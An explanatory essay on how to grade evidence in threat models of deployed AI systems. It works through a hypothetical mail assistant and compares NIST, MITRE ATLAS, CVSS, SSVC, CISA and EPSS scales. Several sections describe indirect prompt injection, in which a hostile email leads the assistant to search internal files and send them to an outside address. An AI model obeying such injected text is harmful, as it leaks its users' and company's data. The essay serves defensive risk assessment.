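# Evidence Standards for Threat Models of Deployed AI Systems

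## What a threat model claims, and which claims need evidence

A threat model is a structured statement of what needs protection in a system, from whom, against which attacks, and by which controls. Software companies have long written threat models for conventional products and now write them for deployed AI systems too. A deployed AI system is a model in use by real users, together with its data, tools, permissions and surrounding software. No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a book chapter on AI security, describes the general procedure. A team draws the system's boundaries, identifies what in it has value, maps how data moves between its parts, and lists the threats and weaknesses it finds. The team then ranks the threats by severity and probability, because an unranked list gives little help in deciding what to fix.

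The ranking is the part that needs evidence, and for AI systems the kinds of evidence vary widely. Some comes from laboratory experiments on models, and some from demonstrated attacks, in which people who mean no harm show that an attack works on a realistic or production system. Some comes from companies' red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Evidence also comes from realized attacks, which real adversaries have used against real targets.

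### Basic terms and a running example

A hypothetical company gives its employees an AI assistant. The assistant runs on a language model the company rents from an outside provider. It reads each employee's incoming mail, searches the company's internal files, and can load web links. It works with the employee's permissions, so it can find any file the employee could open.

An asset is anything of value that the company wants to protect. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes intangible assets such as reputation. Here the assets are the internal files, the mail and the trust of the company's customers. An adversary is a person, group, organization or government that does harm or intends to.

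A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary could exploit. NIST includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software. An obvious candidate in the mail assistant is that a stranger's email and an employee's request both reach the model as text. An exploit is a means of using such a weakness. *Information Security*, a set of Brooklyn College lecture notes, describes it as a tool that "misuses a vulnerability to attack a system". A vulnerability can exist even if no one has built an exploit for it.

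A control is any measure that prevents, limits, detects or reverses an attack. Controls can be technical, such as a filter on incoming mail, or procedural, such as a rule that an employee must approve certain actions. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.

### The main attacks on AI systems

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals and access. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a working model misclassifies it, for example by doctoring a stop sign so that the model labels it a speed limit sign. In data poisoning, the attacker plants or changes examples in the training data to shape what the model learns. Extraction attacks obtain information that the owner meant to keep private, either data the model has seen or details of the model itself. A jailbreak is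 an input that gets around the restrictions on a model's output.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and supplies the text. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim.

These attacks require different kinds of access, which helps determine whether a given adversary could mount one. Poisoning requires control over some of the training data. A jailbreak requires only the ability to use the model. Indirect prompt injection requires control over something the model will read, and for the mail assistant, anyone who can send an email has that control. The underlying flaw, Vassilev and colleagues explain, is that a language model receives data and instructions through the same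 channel. They compare it with the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text a user submits to a database runs as a command.

### Five claims in one entry

An entry in the company's threat model might read: "An outsider could steal internal files by sending the assistant a hostile email." The sentence looks like a single claim. Anyone who wants to act on it, though, needs to believe five separate things, which are written out here with invented figures:

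1. Possibility: the attack is technically possible. Text inside an email can cause a language model with these tools to search files and pass their contents to an outside web address.
2. Feasibility: a named adversary could carry it out on this system. A criminal group that has no account at the company and no inside knowledge, and can only send mail, could do this to the company's assistant as it runs today.
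3. Attempt: someone will try. At least one such group will send such an email within the next twelve months.
4. Harm: the damage would be of a given size. One success would expose the customer contracts that the affected employee can open, at a cost of about $1 million.
5. Mitigation: a control reduces the risk. If the assistant can load links only to sites on an approved list, nine in ten of the attempts that would have succeeded will fail.

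The split follows NIST's risk model, in which assessors separately rate an adversary's capability, intent and choice of targets, the likelihood that an attack begins, the likelihood that it succeeds, its impact, and the effectiveness of controls. NIST also wants likelihoods tied to a specific time frame, hence the twelve months. Without a date, the claim that "someone will try" is almost impossible to disprove.

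Likelihood is the probability that an adversary attempts an attack and that the attempt causes harm. People often use the word for feasibility, which is whether a stated adversary, with stated access and resources, could carry out the attack. A feasible attack can still be unlikely if no adversary has a reason to try it. Likelihood combines the attempt claim with an estimate of how often attempts succeed, and assessors have several rules for combining the two.

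### Why evidence for one claim does not establish the next

For the mail assistant, the possibility claim already has support. Vassilev and colleagues describe research on injections that could make a model inside an email client forward certain messages to an attacker's inbox, and on others that send a user's uploaded data to a web address the attacker controls. An engineer at the company could reasonably treat possibility as settled, but none of that work involved the company's assistant, with its particular model, mail filter and file permissions.

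Showing that an attack is feasible, not just possible, requires comparing the access it assumes with the access a real adversary has. Researchers often study white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. Vassilev and colleagues defend this practice as a test against worst-case adversaries but acknowledge that its assumptions are very strong. Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that much academic work on attacking AI is remote from operational conditions, and that its attacks may fail in real situations. They add that conventional intrusions into the software around a model are often more practical if the attacker has the necessary access.

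The best early evidence on this gap comes from *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), a study done inside a company. The researchers had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users and tried to break them. Their first attempts seldom succeeded, even though they thoroughly knew every software component and the model's parameters, which suggests that a model's weakness can be harder to exploit once the model is part of a product. But they also found that vulnerabilities often came from the way ordinary program logic combined the outputs of several models, and improving each model's accuracy did not remove them. A system can therefore be weaker than a test of its model would indicate. The study predates today's language-model assistants, so its reasoning is more useful here than any particular finding.

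Experiments that assume full access can still apply to closed models, because some attacks transfer. Vassilev and colleagues note that someone can develop an attack on a model whose weights are public and then use it against a closed model that offers only query access. The evidence has to show whether a given attack depends on the assumed access.

Suppose that the company's own testers now send hostile emails from an outside account and obtain files. They have shown that the attack is feasible, at least for an adversary as skilled as they are, but have learned little about whether anyone will try it. NIST gives three reasons why an adversary would not begin an attack: the adversary lacks the capability, does not expect the attack to achieve anything, or is not targeting this organization. A successful test addresses the first reason and perhaps part of the second. A criminal group may still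 prefer to trick an employee into giving up a password, if that takes fewer resources and yields the same files. Evtimov and colleagues recommend weighing what an attacker stands to gain against the resources the attack would take, and they judged unsophisticated attacks more probable than the elaborate ones in most of the research literature.

The reverse inference also fails. Hostile emails in the company's logs would show that somebody is trying, but not that the attempts can work. Only one step in the list needs no separate evidence, because proving that an adversary can carry out the attack on this system also proves that the attack is possible.

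Harm depends on different facts. The same email, with the same chance of success, does far more damage in the finance director's mailbox than in a new intern's. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an analysis for the security firm NCC Group, treats every asset that a language model can reach as exposed, and recommends that designers regard the model itself as a potential threat actor. The company can set an upper limit on harm by treating every reachable asset as exposed in the same way. On that view, the evidence for the harm claim is mostly an inventory of the files each employee can open, the contracts' terms on disclosure, and the cost of a breach. Attack experiments don't supply this information, though they may show how much of the theoretical maximum an attacker could actually obtain.

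The mitigation claim is the easiest to accept without evidence, because a large potential harm makes people want a defence to work. The severity of an attack is no evidence that the approved list stops it. Showing that the list stops the testers' own emails is not enough either, because adversaries respond to controls by changing their timing, target or method, which NIST calls threat shifting. A fair test therefore includes adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look powerful until someone tries an attack that their designers had not foreseen. Even if the nine-in-ten figure holds, the residual risk includes more than the remaining tenth, because a list of approved websites does not stop a hostile email from making the assistant give an employee a false summary.

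### Why evidence about AI systems ages quickly

Evidence about any computer system goes out of date. NIST stated in 2012 that the validity of a risk assessment is "bounded in time", because organizations, systems and threats all change. The problem is worse for AI systems, partly because a single test can mislead even on the day someone runs it.

Language models often give different outputs for the same input. According to nccdavid, this inconsistency makes models harder to defend and successful attacks harder to confirm. Suppose a hostile email works on the assistant once in every twenty tries, and the tries are independent. A tester who sends it ten times has a 60 percent chance of seeing ten failures (0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60), and may well report that the assistant is safe. A criminal who sends it to a hundred employees has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one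 success. For this reason, researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of attack goals that succeed under stated test conditions. One success shows that an attack is possible but gives almost no idea of the rate, and a handful of failures establishes very little.

The model can also change after the company tests it. Different organizations often train a model, host it and build applications on it. The company in the example only builds the application, and its provider can retrain or replace the model behind the same product name without notice. A result from March may therefore not apply to the model in use in June. An email that used to fail might work against the new version, or the reverse. Even if the model stayed the same, the evidence would become outdated as new attacks appeared. Vassilev and colleagues describe evaluations as measuring vulnerability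 "at a particular moment in time", and warn that current methods may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find.

The risk also depends on the tools and permissions around the model. Smith and Ingram point out that a malicious query to an agent, a model that can take actions by itself, may become a breach if the agent has too much autonomy, since it can run database commands if connected to a database and run code if given access to a terminal. Without those connections, the same query to the same model may produce nothing worse than odd text. An administrator could invalidate the results of a careful security test of the mail assistant in an afternoon, without changing the model, by letting the assistant send mail. The approved list of websites would then no longer cover every route out of the company, and the nine-in-ten figure would no longer describe the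 risk of theft.

The five claims probably go out of date at different rates. A demonstration that injected text can redirect a language model remains informative for years, at least until models process data and instructions separately. The feasibility and mitigation claims are easier to invalidate because they concern one configuration. The attempt claim changes with criminals' interests, which the company cannot control. The harm claim changes whenever someone adds a sensitive folder to the files the assistant can search.

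Vassilev and colleagues suggest continuous evaluation after deployment as a partial remedy. This helps only if each result is reported with enough detail for a later reader to judge whether it still applies: the date, the model version, the enabled tools and permissions, the attacker's assumed access, and the number of runs. A result without those details can still support the possibility claim, but it is weak evidence for any claim about what an outsider could do to the assistant today.

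## Published scales for grading evidence of an attack

Several security organizations publish scales that reduce the evidence about an attack to one word or number. Some scales grade an event that threatens a particular organization, some a general method of attack, and some a flaw in a single product. Their labels are therefore not interchangeable, even though "demonstrated", "proof of concept" and "anticipated" might all describe the same piece of research.

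### What each scale grades

The NIST risk guide of 2012, which NIST still lists as final, includes a scale for the relevance of a threat event to an organization. Its levels, from the top, are:

- Confirmed: the organization itself has seen the event, or the technique behind it.
- Expected: the organization's peers or partners have seen it.
- Anticipated: a trusted source has reported it.
- Predicted: a trusted source has predicted it.
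- Possible: a somewhat credible source has described it.

Assessors can also mark an event as not applicable, for instance because the attack assumes technology that the organization does not have. The levels mix several judgements: "expected" and "anticipated" differ in who saw the event, "anticipated" and "predicted" differ in whether anyone saw it, and "possible" accepts a less credible source. NIST offers the scale as an example that organizations may adapt.

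MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS divides attacks into techniques, which are general methods such as prompt injection, and narrower sub-techniques. Since September 2025, its data have included a maturity grade, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as "the level of evidence behind the technique's use". A technique is feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting, demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, and realized if a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

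The name "Feasible" is confusing because the grade corresponds roughly to the possibility claim in the mail assistant's threat model, not the feasibility claim.

ATLAS is growing quickly. The September 2025 release contained 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. By August 2026 EC-Council, a cybersecurity training body, put the total at 170, presumably including sub-techniques. The official data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), had by then reached version 2026.07. Neither total comes with a breakdown by maturity. Of the first ten entries in *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, the data file for version 5.1.0 from late 2025, two are rated feasible, six demonstrated and two realized. Those ten mostly concern how attackers gather information, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere in the catalogue.

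One of the ten is reading a company's technical blogs to learn about its AI systems. Anyone can do this, yet it has the lowest grade, feasible. The grade evidently depends on what people have documented, so a low grade doesn't mean that a technique is difficult.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, released version 4.0 in 2023. The score depends partly on exploit maturity. *Exploit Maturity*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the levels. A vulnerability is "unreported" if the assessor knows of no public exploit code, no reported attempts and no tools that simplify an attack. It is "proof of concept" if exploit code is public but the assessor knows of no reported attempts or such tools. It is "attacked",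 the top level, if someone has reported an attack, successful or not, or if tools that simplify attacks exist, even privately.

The four levels in older versions of CVSS depended much more on how well the exploit worked. Proof-of-concept code might need "substantial hand tuning by a skilled attacker", "functional" code worked in most situations, and the top level included code that worked in every situation. Version 4.0 dropped these distinctions, which would have been useful for language models. On the current scale, a hostile email that works once in twenty tries and one that works every time are both proofs of concept.

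The same Carnegie Mellon centre maintains Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a set of decision trees for deciding how urgently to fix a vulnerability. One input is exploitation, which is graded as none, public proof of concept, or active. "Active" requires reliable evidence that real attackers are using the exploit. "Public proof of concept" also covers a vulnerability with a well-known method of exploitation, even if nobody has published code for that flaw.

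The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has no levels. To be listed, a vulnerability must have an identifier in CVE (the public register of disclosed vulnerabilities), reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor. CISA counts both attempted and successful exploitation, but not scanning, research or published proof-of-concept code.

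FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Each day, a statistical model estimates, for every vulnerability with a CVE identifier, the probability that exploitation activity will be observed in the next 30 days. The estimate covers activity anywhere, so a score of 0.10 does not mean that a given company has a ten percent chance of facing an attack. FIRST released the fourth version of the model in March 2025. An advantage of EPSS over verbal scales is that anyone can later compare its forecasts with what happened.

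### One attack on every scale

Suppose a researcher publishes an attack on another company's assistant, which also reads incoming mail and searches internal files. A single hostile email made the live product send a file to an outside address. The researcher used only test accounts, published enough detail for others to repeat the attack, and found no sign that criminals had used it. (EchoLeak, demonstrated by researchers on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, is a real case of this type.) The mail assistant's team now wants to grade the evidence.

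| Scale | What it grades | Levels, weakest first | Grade for this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST relevance | A threat event, for one organization | Possible, predicted, anticipated, expected, confirmed | Anticipated |
| ATLAS maturity | A technique | Feasible, demonstrated, realized | Demonstrated |
| CVSS 4.0 exploit maturity | A vulnerability | Unreported, proof of concept, attacked | Proof of concept |
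| SSVC exploitation | A vulnerability | None, public proof of concept, active | Public proof of concept |
| CISA catalogue | A vulnerability with a CVE identifier | Not listed, listed | Not listed |
| EPSS | A vulnerability with a CVE identifier | A probability from 0 to 1 | A daily forecast, or no score if the flaw has no identifier |

The NIST grade is the most open to argument. "Anticipated" fits if the team trusts the researcher, because a trusted source has reported the technique. "Expected" is also defensible if the other company is a peer and its staff saw the hostile email arrive, since the definition does not require the sender to be a criminal. A team that considers the researcher only somewhat credible would choose "possible". If the mail assistant could not send data outside the company, the attack would not apply.

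On the ATLAS scale, an attack's grade depends on which technique the assessor files it under. The hostile email belongs under MITRE's *Indirect*, the entry for indirect prompt injection. In May 2026, PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS data, listed this sub-technique as demonstrated. Another copy, insidejob's *LLM Prompt Injection*, had already listed the parent technique, which covers prompt injection of any kind, as realized in April. An assessor who cites the parent therefore reports a stronger grade on the same evidence. The researcher's work changes neither grade, because further demonstrations do not change the grade of a technique that already counts as demonstrated, even if they are much more realistic or reliable than the first.

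The CVSS grade depends on what the researcher chose to publish. If the article had described the theft but withheld the details, the flaw would have counted as unreported, even though the attack would have worked just as well. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, mentions public instructions as well as public code, which matters for prompt injection because the exploit may be only a paragraph of text.

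Most of the apparent disagreement arises because the grades apply to different objects, which are listed in the table's second column. A technique can be demonstrated, a flaw in one vendor's product can have a public proof of concept, and the resulting threat to a second company can be anticipated, all at the same time. Someone could mistakenly carry a grade from one object to another, for example by applying "proof of concept" to the mail assistant when it describes the other company's product.

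The scales also cover the five claims very unevenly. The ATLAS grade is good evidence that the attack is possible, but the company still has to compare its own system with the one the researcher attacked. SSVC, the CISA catalogue and EPSS mostly concern attempts, and those are on somebody else's software. Even NIST's "confirmed" establishes only that the company has seen the technique, which may have failed. No level on any of these scales establishes the size of the harm or the effect of the list of approved websites.

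### What to assume when nobody knows

An assessor often has no reliable information about whether anyone has exploited a vulnerability. In CVSS 4.0, the assessor can then leave exploit maturity "not defined", and the calculation treats the vulnerability as attacked. Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation for a software library that handles the scores, includes the official explanation that this default assumes the worst case. An assessor who has threat intelligence but has found nothing in it chooses "unreported" instead. According to FIRST's specification, confirming the absence of both exploitation and public exploit code lowers the score. Evidence about exploitation can therefore lower a CVSS score from its default but cannot raise it.

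Many readers of published scores see only the base score, which reflects the technical severity of the flaw and includes no threat information. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) stresses that this score measures severity, not risk, and that nobody should rely on it alone. Because the base score already includes the assumption of an active attacker, a high score is not evidence that one exists.

NIST lets each organization decide how much evidence it requires to consider a threat event. The organization rates each event on the relevance scale and gives no further consideration to those it judges irrelevant. A risk-averse organization considers events at a wide range of levels, perhaps everything down to "possible". One that accepts more risk is, in NIST's words, "more likely to require substantive evidence" before it takes a threat event seriously. Where likelihood is highly uncertain, NIST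 also lets assessors assume that an event is certain to happen sometime in the foreseeable future, that an event nobody has observed is unlikely, or anything in between.

Both approaches can be reasonable because they apply to different kinds of list. A CVSS assessor starts with a known vulnerability, and a false alarm usually means that the company installs an update earlier than it otherwise would have. A threat-modelling team starts with everything an adversary might do. If the team assumed that attackers were already doing all of it, it could no longer use evidence of attempts to tell threats apart, and would have to rank them by severity and technical difficulty alone. Defences against elaborate attacks from the research literature would then compete for funding with defences against the crude attacks that criminals prefer.

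For the mail assistant, the worst-case assumption seems right for hostile emails, because the weakness exists, outsiders can reach it, and sending an email costs almost nothing. The team can reasonably wait for evidence before defending against a plot to poison the model provider's training data so that the assistant leaks one company's contracts. The choice should depend on how much of the attack path the team has verified and how expensive a precaution would be, rather than on a general appetite for risk.

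Requiring evidence of an attack also assumes that somebody would notice it. If a company keeps no record of what its assistant reads and where it sends data, it cannot reach "confirmed" for any theft through that route. If its peers keep no such records either, it cannot reach "expected". A team that considers only those two levels would then drop the threat because nobody had looked for it. NIST partly acknowledges this problem when it observes that assumptions based on a lack of specific or credible information may reduce an organization's tolerance for risk. That observation supports using the CVSS default when a company has poor records, at least until they improve.

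### Whether a higher level means stronger evidence

People naturally read these levels as a ranking. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter for technique maturity on the ATLAS website and presents it as a way to prioritize emerging and mature threats. That use makes sense only if "realized" reliably outranks "demonstrated", and two invented cases show where it might not.

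Suppose a research team attacks a live assistant 500 times and succeeds 100 times. The team reports the date and which tools were switched on, and it keeps complete logs. The vendor reproduces the result. Suppose also that a security company writes in a blog post that an unnamed customer lost data to prompt injection. The post gives no product, date or logs, and the thief may have used a stolen password instead. If ATLAS accepted both accounts, the blog post would support the higher grade.

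The blog post might deserve the higher rank as evidence that criminals try this sort of attack, because one true report of a theft is better evidence of that than any number of researchers' tests. The tests are better for almost every other purpose. They show that the attack works, how often, and under which conditions, and defenders can repeat them after installing a control. A single ranking therefore cannot show that a well-tested demonstration can be stronger evidence of feasibility than a poorly documented incident, but weaker evidence that criminals attempt the attack.

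The scales handle this problem with varying success. NIST's scale can reverse the order of the two cases, because it rates a demonstration reported by a trusted source as "anticipated" and an incident described by a somewhat credible source as only "possible". SSVC and the CISA catalogue require reliable evidence of exploitation, which should exclude the blog post. CVSS once had a separate metric, report confidence, for the credibility of the report, but *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists it among the metrics that FIRST retired. A CVSS assessor who doubts a report of an attack now has to decide whether to believe it and has no field for recording the doubt.

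The rankings also fail to match the strength of the evidence in other cases. In CVSS 4.0, an unsuccessful attack by a real adversary outranks a working exploit that anyone can download, because "attacked" includes failed attempts. This makes sense as a measure of attackers' interest but is misleading as a measure of danger. On NIST's scale, a business partner's vague recollection of a strange email outranks a detailed forensic report from a trusted government agency, because the partner saw the event and the agency only reported it. NIST probably intended proximity as a sign of relevance, which the scale is meant to measure, but being closer to the event doesn't necessarily make the partner's evidence better.

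It is safer to treat the levels as categories than as amounts. "Realized" means that a source attributes the attack to a real adversary, and "demonstrated" means that someone showed it on a realistic system. The quality of the evidence needs a separate entry that lists the number of trials, the available logs and whether anyone independent has checked the result.

### Services without a version the customer can name

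CVSS, SSVC, the CISA catalogue and EPSS were developed around software that customers install. If a flaw affects versions 4.1 to 4.6 of a product, for example, the vendor may fix it in version 4.7, and the grade helps customers decide how quickly to update. But a provider may change a hosted AI service several times between the discovery of an attack and its publication, so the system the researcher attacked may no longer exist by the time the mail assistant's team reads the article.

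A flaw in a hosted AI service may have no CVE entry, and without one it cannot receive an EPSS score or enter the CISA catalogue. Since 2024, Microsoft has issued identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers have nothing to install, but providers have considerable discretion over whether to do so. CISA's requirement of a clear remedy is also an obstacle. If the provider has already fixed the service, customers have nothing to do, and if the weakness is inherent in how language models read text, there may be no complete fix.

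The catalogue works better when the AI product is ordinary installed software with an ordinary flaw. In May 2025, for example, CISA added to it a vulnerability in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that let outsiders run code on a server without logging in. Absence from the catalogue is fairly informative about that kind of product but offers almost no reassurance about a hosted assistant.

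ATLAS avoids the version problem because it grades techniques, but its grades do not expire. They are based on what has happened at least once, so a technique that criminals used against a model its owner has since withdrawn remains "realized", whether or not it would work against current models. EPSS forecasts, by contrast, can fall from one day to the next, and the CVSS documentation on Docs.rs recommends updating exploit maturity as often as possible. But frequent updates do not capture changes that outsiders cannot see, such as a provider's unannounced change to a filter.

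A provider's fix also makes some grades outdated but not others. Once the other company's assistant stops obeying the researcher's email, the CVSS grade describes a vulnerability that no longer exists. The technique survives the fix because the underlying flaw remains, and a differently worded email might work on the repaired product. The threat to the mail assistant therefore remains "anticipated". NIST's scale probably suits hosted AI best of those here, since it grades a technique's relevance to one organization and needs neither a version number nor an identifier.

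A grade still needs a date. NIST advises organizations to decide in advance how long an assessment remains usable. In its example, the assessment of a security control may be relevant only until the next release of the product that provides the control. Customers may not see the releases of a hosted model. A fixed retest date is a crude substitute for tracking them, but it at least stops an old grade from lasting indefinitely.

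A usable record for the mail assistant might read: "This attack is graded 'anticipated'. In March a researcher stole test files from another company's live assistant, which had mail reading and link loading switched on. In April the vendor reported a fix, which no outsider has tested. The mail assistant has both features. It was last tested in May and is due for a retest by August." If an administrator removes link loading, and the assistant has no other way to send data out, the team can change the grade to "not applicable". If the provider replaces the model in June, the grade stands, but the team must repeat the May test.

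## What laboratory attacks show about deployed systems

A laboratory attack is one that researchers carry out on a model or system they have set up for the purpose, rather than on a product in use. The result is good evidence that an attack is possible. It supports a feasibility claim only if the conditions of the experiment also hold for the adversary and the system in question. Five conditions matter most:

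- Access: the adversary can reach the same parts of the system as the researchers did, such as its inputs, its answers, its training data or a copy of the model.
- Knowledge: the adversary knows as much about the model, the data and the processing around them.
- Query budget: the adversary can send as many trial inputs and see as much of each response.
- Control over inputs: the adversary can change whatever the researchers changed, and the altered input still does its job.
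- Other safeguards: the deployed system has no filter, reviewer or second model that would stop the attack and that the laboratory lacked.

It is easy to overlook how much control over inputs a laboratory attack assumes. A network intrusion detection system watches a company's traffic for signs of attack, but its model's input is usually a list of measurements of that traffic, such as the length of the longest packet. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reports that most laboratory attacks on these systems alter the measurements directly. An outsider cannot reach the measurements and has to alter the traffic instead, guessing which measurements the model uses. The altered traffic must also still cross the network and do harm, which the paper says researchers seldom check.

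### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

Researchers usually describe an attacker's access and knowledge with one of three labels. A white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the model and its training data. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) defines a grey-box attacker as one who knows only some of this and can interact with the system in limited ways. A black-box attacker has minimal access, such as the ability to send inputs to a service and receive answers, and does not know what kind of model or data the service uses.

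Full access to a model lets an attacker compute its gradient, which measures how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output. The attacker can then use the gradient to calculate which changes will fool the model. Without it, an attacker has to guess, query the model repeatedly, or build a substitute model and hope that an attack on the substitute also works on the original.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) found in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that researchers use labels such as "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. In one example from a conference poster by Apruzzese and colleagues, Shan and colleagues call an attacker who lacks the training data "white-box", while Hui and colleagues call almost the same attacker "gray-box". Some supposedly black-box attacks on intrusion detection assume that the attacker knows which measurements the model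 uses, which elShehaby and Matrawy consider incompatible with the label. A threat model should therefore list what the attacker knows and can access, and omit the label or at least not rely on it.

*Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) studies grey-box access because most real attackers probably have partial knowledge. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for white-box attacks.

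### What outsiders can reach in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89 percent tested only neural networks, 63 percent concentrated on computer vision, and 80 percent ran their experiments on standard benchmarks. The figures predate today's language-model assistants and are now mainly of historical interest, but the reviewers' point that attackers face a whole system rather than a single model still applies. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which had four layers that combined machine learning with other methods. A spammer had to get past all four and received no immediate verdict to learn from.

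In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) compared the assumptions of published attacks with the systems that practitioners run. From April to July 2023, they recruited 271 people who worked directly with AI models or data, mostly through social media and professional groups. Participants answered an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions, which 201 completed. Just over half had models in production. The questions about access covered what a third party, meaning anyone outside the company and its clients, could see or change.

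The most common answer, at 32.8 percent, was that outsiders could send the model inputs and see its outputs but had no access to the training data or the model itself. The second most common, at 25.1 percent, was that outsiders had none of this access. Only 4.1 percent of respondents described a system that met the conditions for white-box evasion, while 34.6 percent described one that met the conditions for black-box evasion. Direct access to training data was also rare, at 6.6 percent.

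Grosse and colleagues concluded that all six types of attack they considered are possible against some real systems, but that researchers tend to be too generous to the attacker. Of 16 poisoning papers in a survey they consulted, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30 percent of the training data. Most companies in the sample took either a much larger share of their data from public sources or none at all. The low figure for direct access may understate the opportunity for attack, because an attacker might alter public data before a company collects it.

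The query budgets in the research literature are realistic for about a quarter of the systems surveyed. Grosse and colleagues stress that many published evasion attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that few companies offer, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more. When asked how many queries an outsider could make, 36.5 percent of respondents answered none, 15.5 percent fewer than 100, 4.8 percent between 100 and 1,000, and 8.5 percent a higher limit. Another 15.6 percent set no limit, and the rest did not answer. Systems that allow more than 1,000 queries therefore make up 24.1 percent of the sample.

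The survey's respondents were also mainly in Europe and North America, reported on their own systems, and could describe only the routes they knew about. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be higher. The survey is less informative still about the hypothetical company with the mail assistant, because the recruiters turned away people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The sample therefore leaves out many teams that build on a rented language model, and its percentages are poor estimates for them.

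### Sorting the supposedly real cases

If laboratory assumptions are often unrealistic, cases from outside the laboratory should be more convincing. Raff and colleagues looked for malicious attacks on businesses, governments and other organizations. They took most of their candidates from ATLAS's case studies, dropped those without a detailed source and those in which people used no algorithm, and added several prominent papers that presented their attacks as practical. The final set had eight cases. The last column of the table relates each objection to the five claims in a threat-model entry.

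| Case | Main objections by Raff and colleagues | Claim in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that evaded Cylance's antivirus product | Researchers disclosed the flaw, with no confirmed criminal use | Attempt |
| Copying a translation service's model | The test covered one pair of languages, and copying a full service would take over 5,000 such runs | Attempt |
| Leaked code and training data from a facial recognition service | The leak made attacks possible, but nobody confirmed one | Attempt |
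| A printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition | The test was academic, and such an obvious patch attracts attention | Feasibility, attempt |
| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter | Researchers disclosed the flaw, and other parts of the filter still worked | Attempt, harm |
| Theft of $77 million through a Chinese tax office's face recognition | Better identity checks could have prevented much of it | Mitigation |
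| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | None, though neither side needed machine learning | None |
| Fooling a system that recognizes speakers by voice | The attack seemed to need a known room and a fixed distance to the microphone | Feasibility, attempt |

Most of the objections are about whether attackers have tried these methods. In six of the eight cases, nobody had confirmed that a malicious attacker used the method. That is a good reason to doubt that criminals were using it in 2023, but a weak reason to doubt that they could. The Cylance attack worked on a commercial product. It also met the access condition, because the company sold its software to home users, so anyone could buy a copy and study it.

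The objection to the tax case is different. Thieves used stolen photographs and deepfakes to impersonate other people, and they got the money. Better identity checks might have stopped them, which is a useful lesson about controls, but the attack still happened and caused a known loss. A team that excluded all eight cases from its evidence because Raff and colleagues found fault with most of them would lose its best example of harm.

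### The argument that companies can ignore these attacks

Many practitioners draw a stronger conclusion from this record. Their argument has five steps:

1. Real attackers use the cheapest means that will achieve their aim.
2. Against almost every deployed system, simple means are cheaper than laboratory attacks.
3. Real attackers will therefore hardly ever use laboratory attacks.
4. A defence is worth its cost only if real attackers are likely to use the attack it stops.
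5. Companies can therefore ignore laboratory attacks.

The least controversial premise is that attackers economize. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who described cybercrime as a business. In his view, calculating an adversarial input "is not the expensive part", and building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no telltale pattern costs more.

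Several sources offer evidence that simple methods take less effort. Raff and colleagues observe that someone who wants to falsify a cancer diagnosis could alter the medical record with far less effort than it takes to manipulate a scan so that a model misreads it. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, two of the top three teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners needed 320 queries, but they were the last team to submit a solution. Apruzzese and colleagues take this as a warning that an attack with few queries can still require a great deal of human labour.

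The researchers also looked for direct evidence of what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then examined phishing pages from a security company's detector, which had been uncertain about some 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of those pages differed from anything in the training data, and in a small subset of the rest the team found tricks that had been familiar for decades.

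This is useful evidence about ordinary phishing, but it could easily miss the attacks in question. The sample contained only pages on which the detector was unsure. A well-made adversarial page might have produced a confident wrong answer and so never reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues are suitably cautious about whether real attackers compute gradients, writing in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

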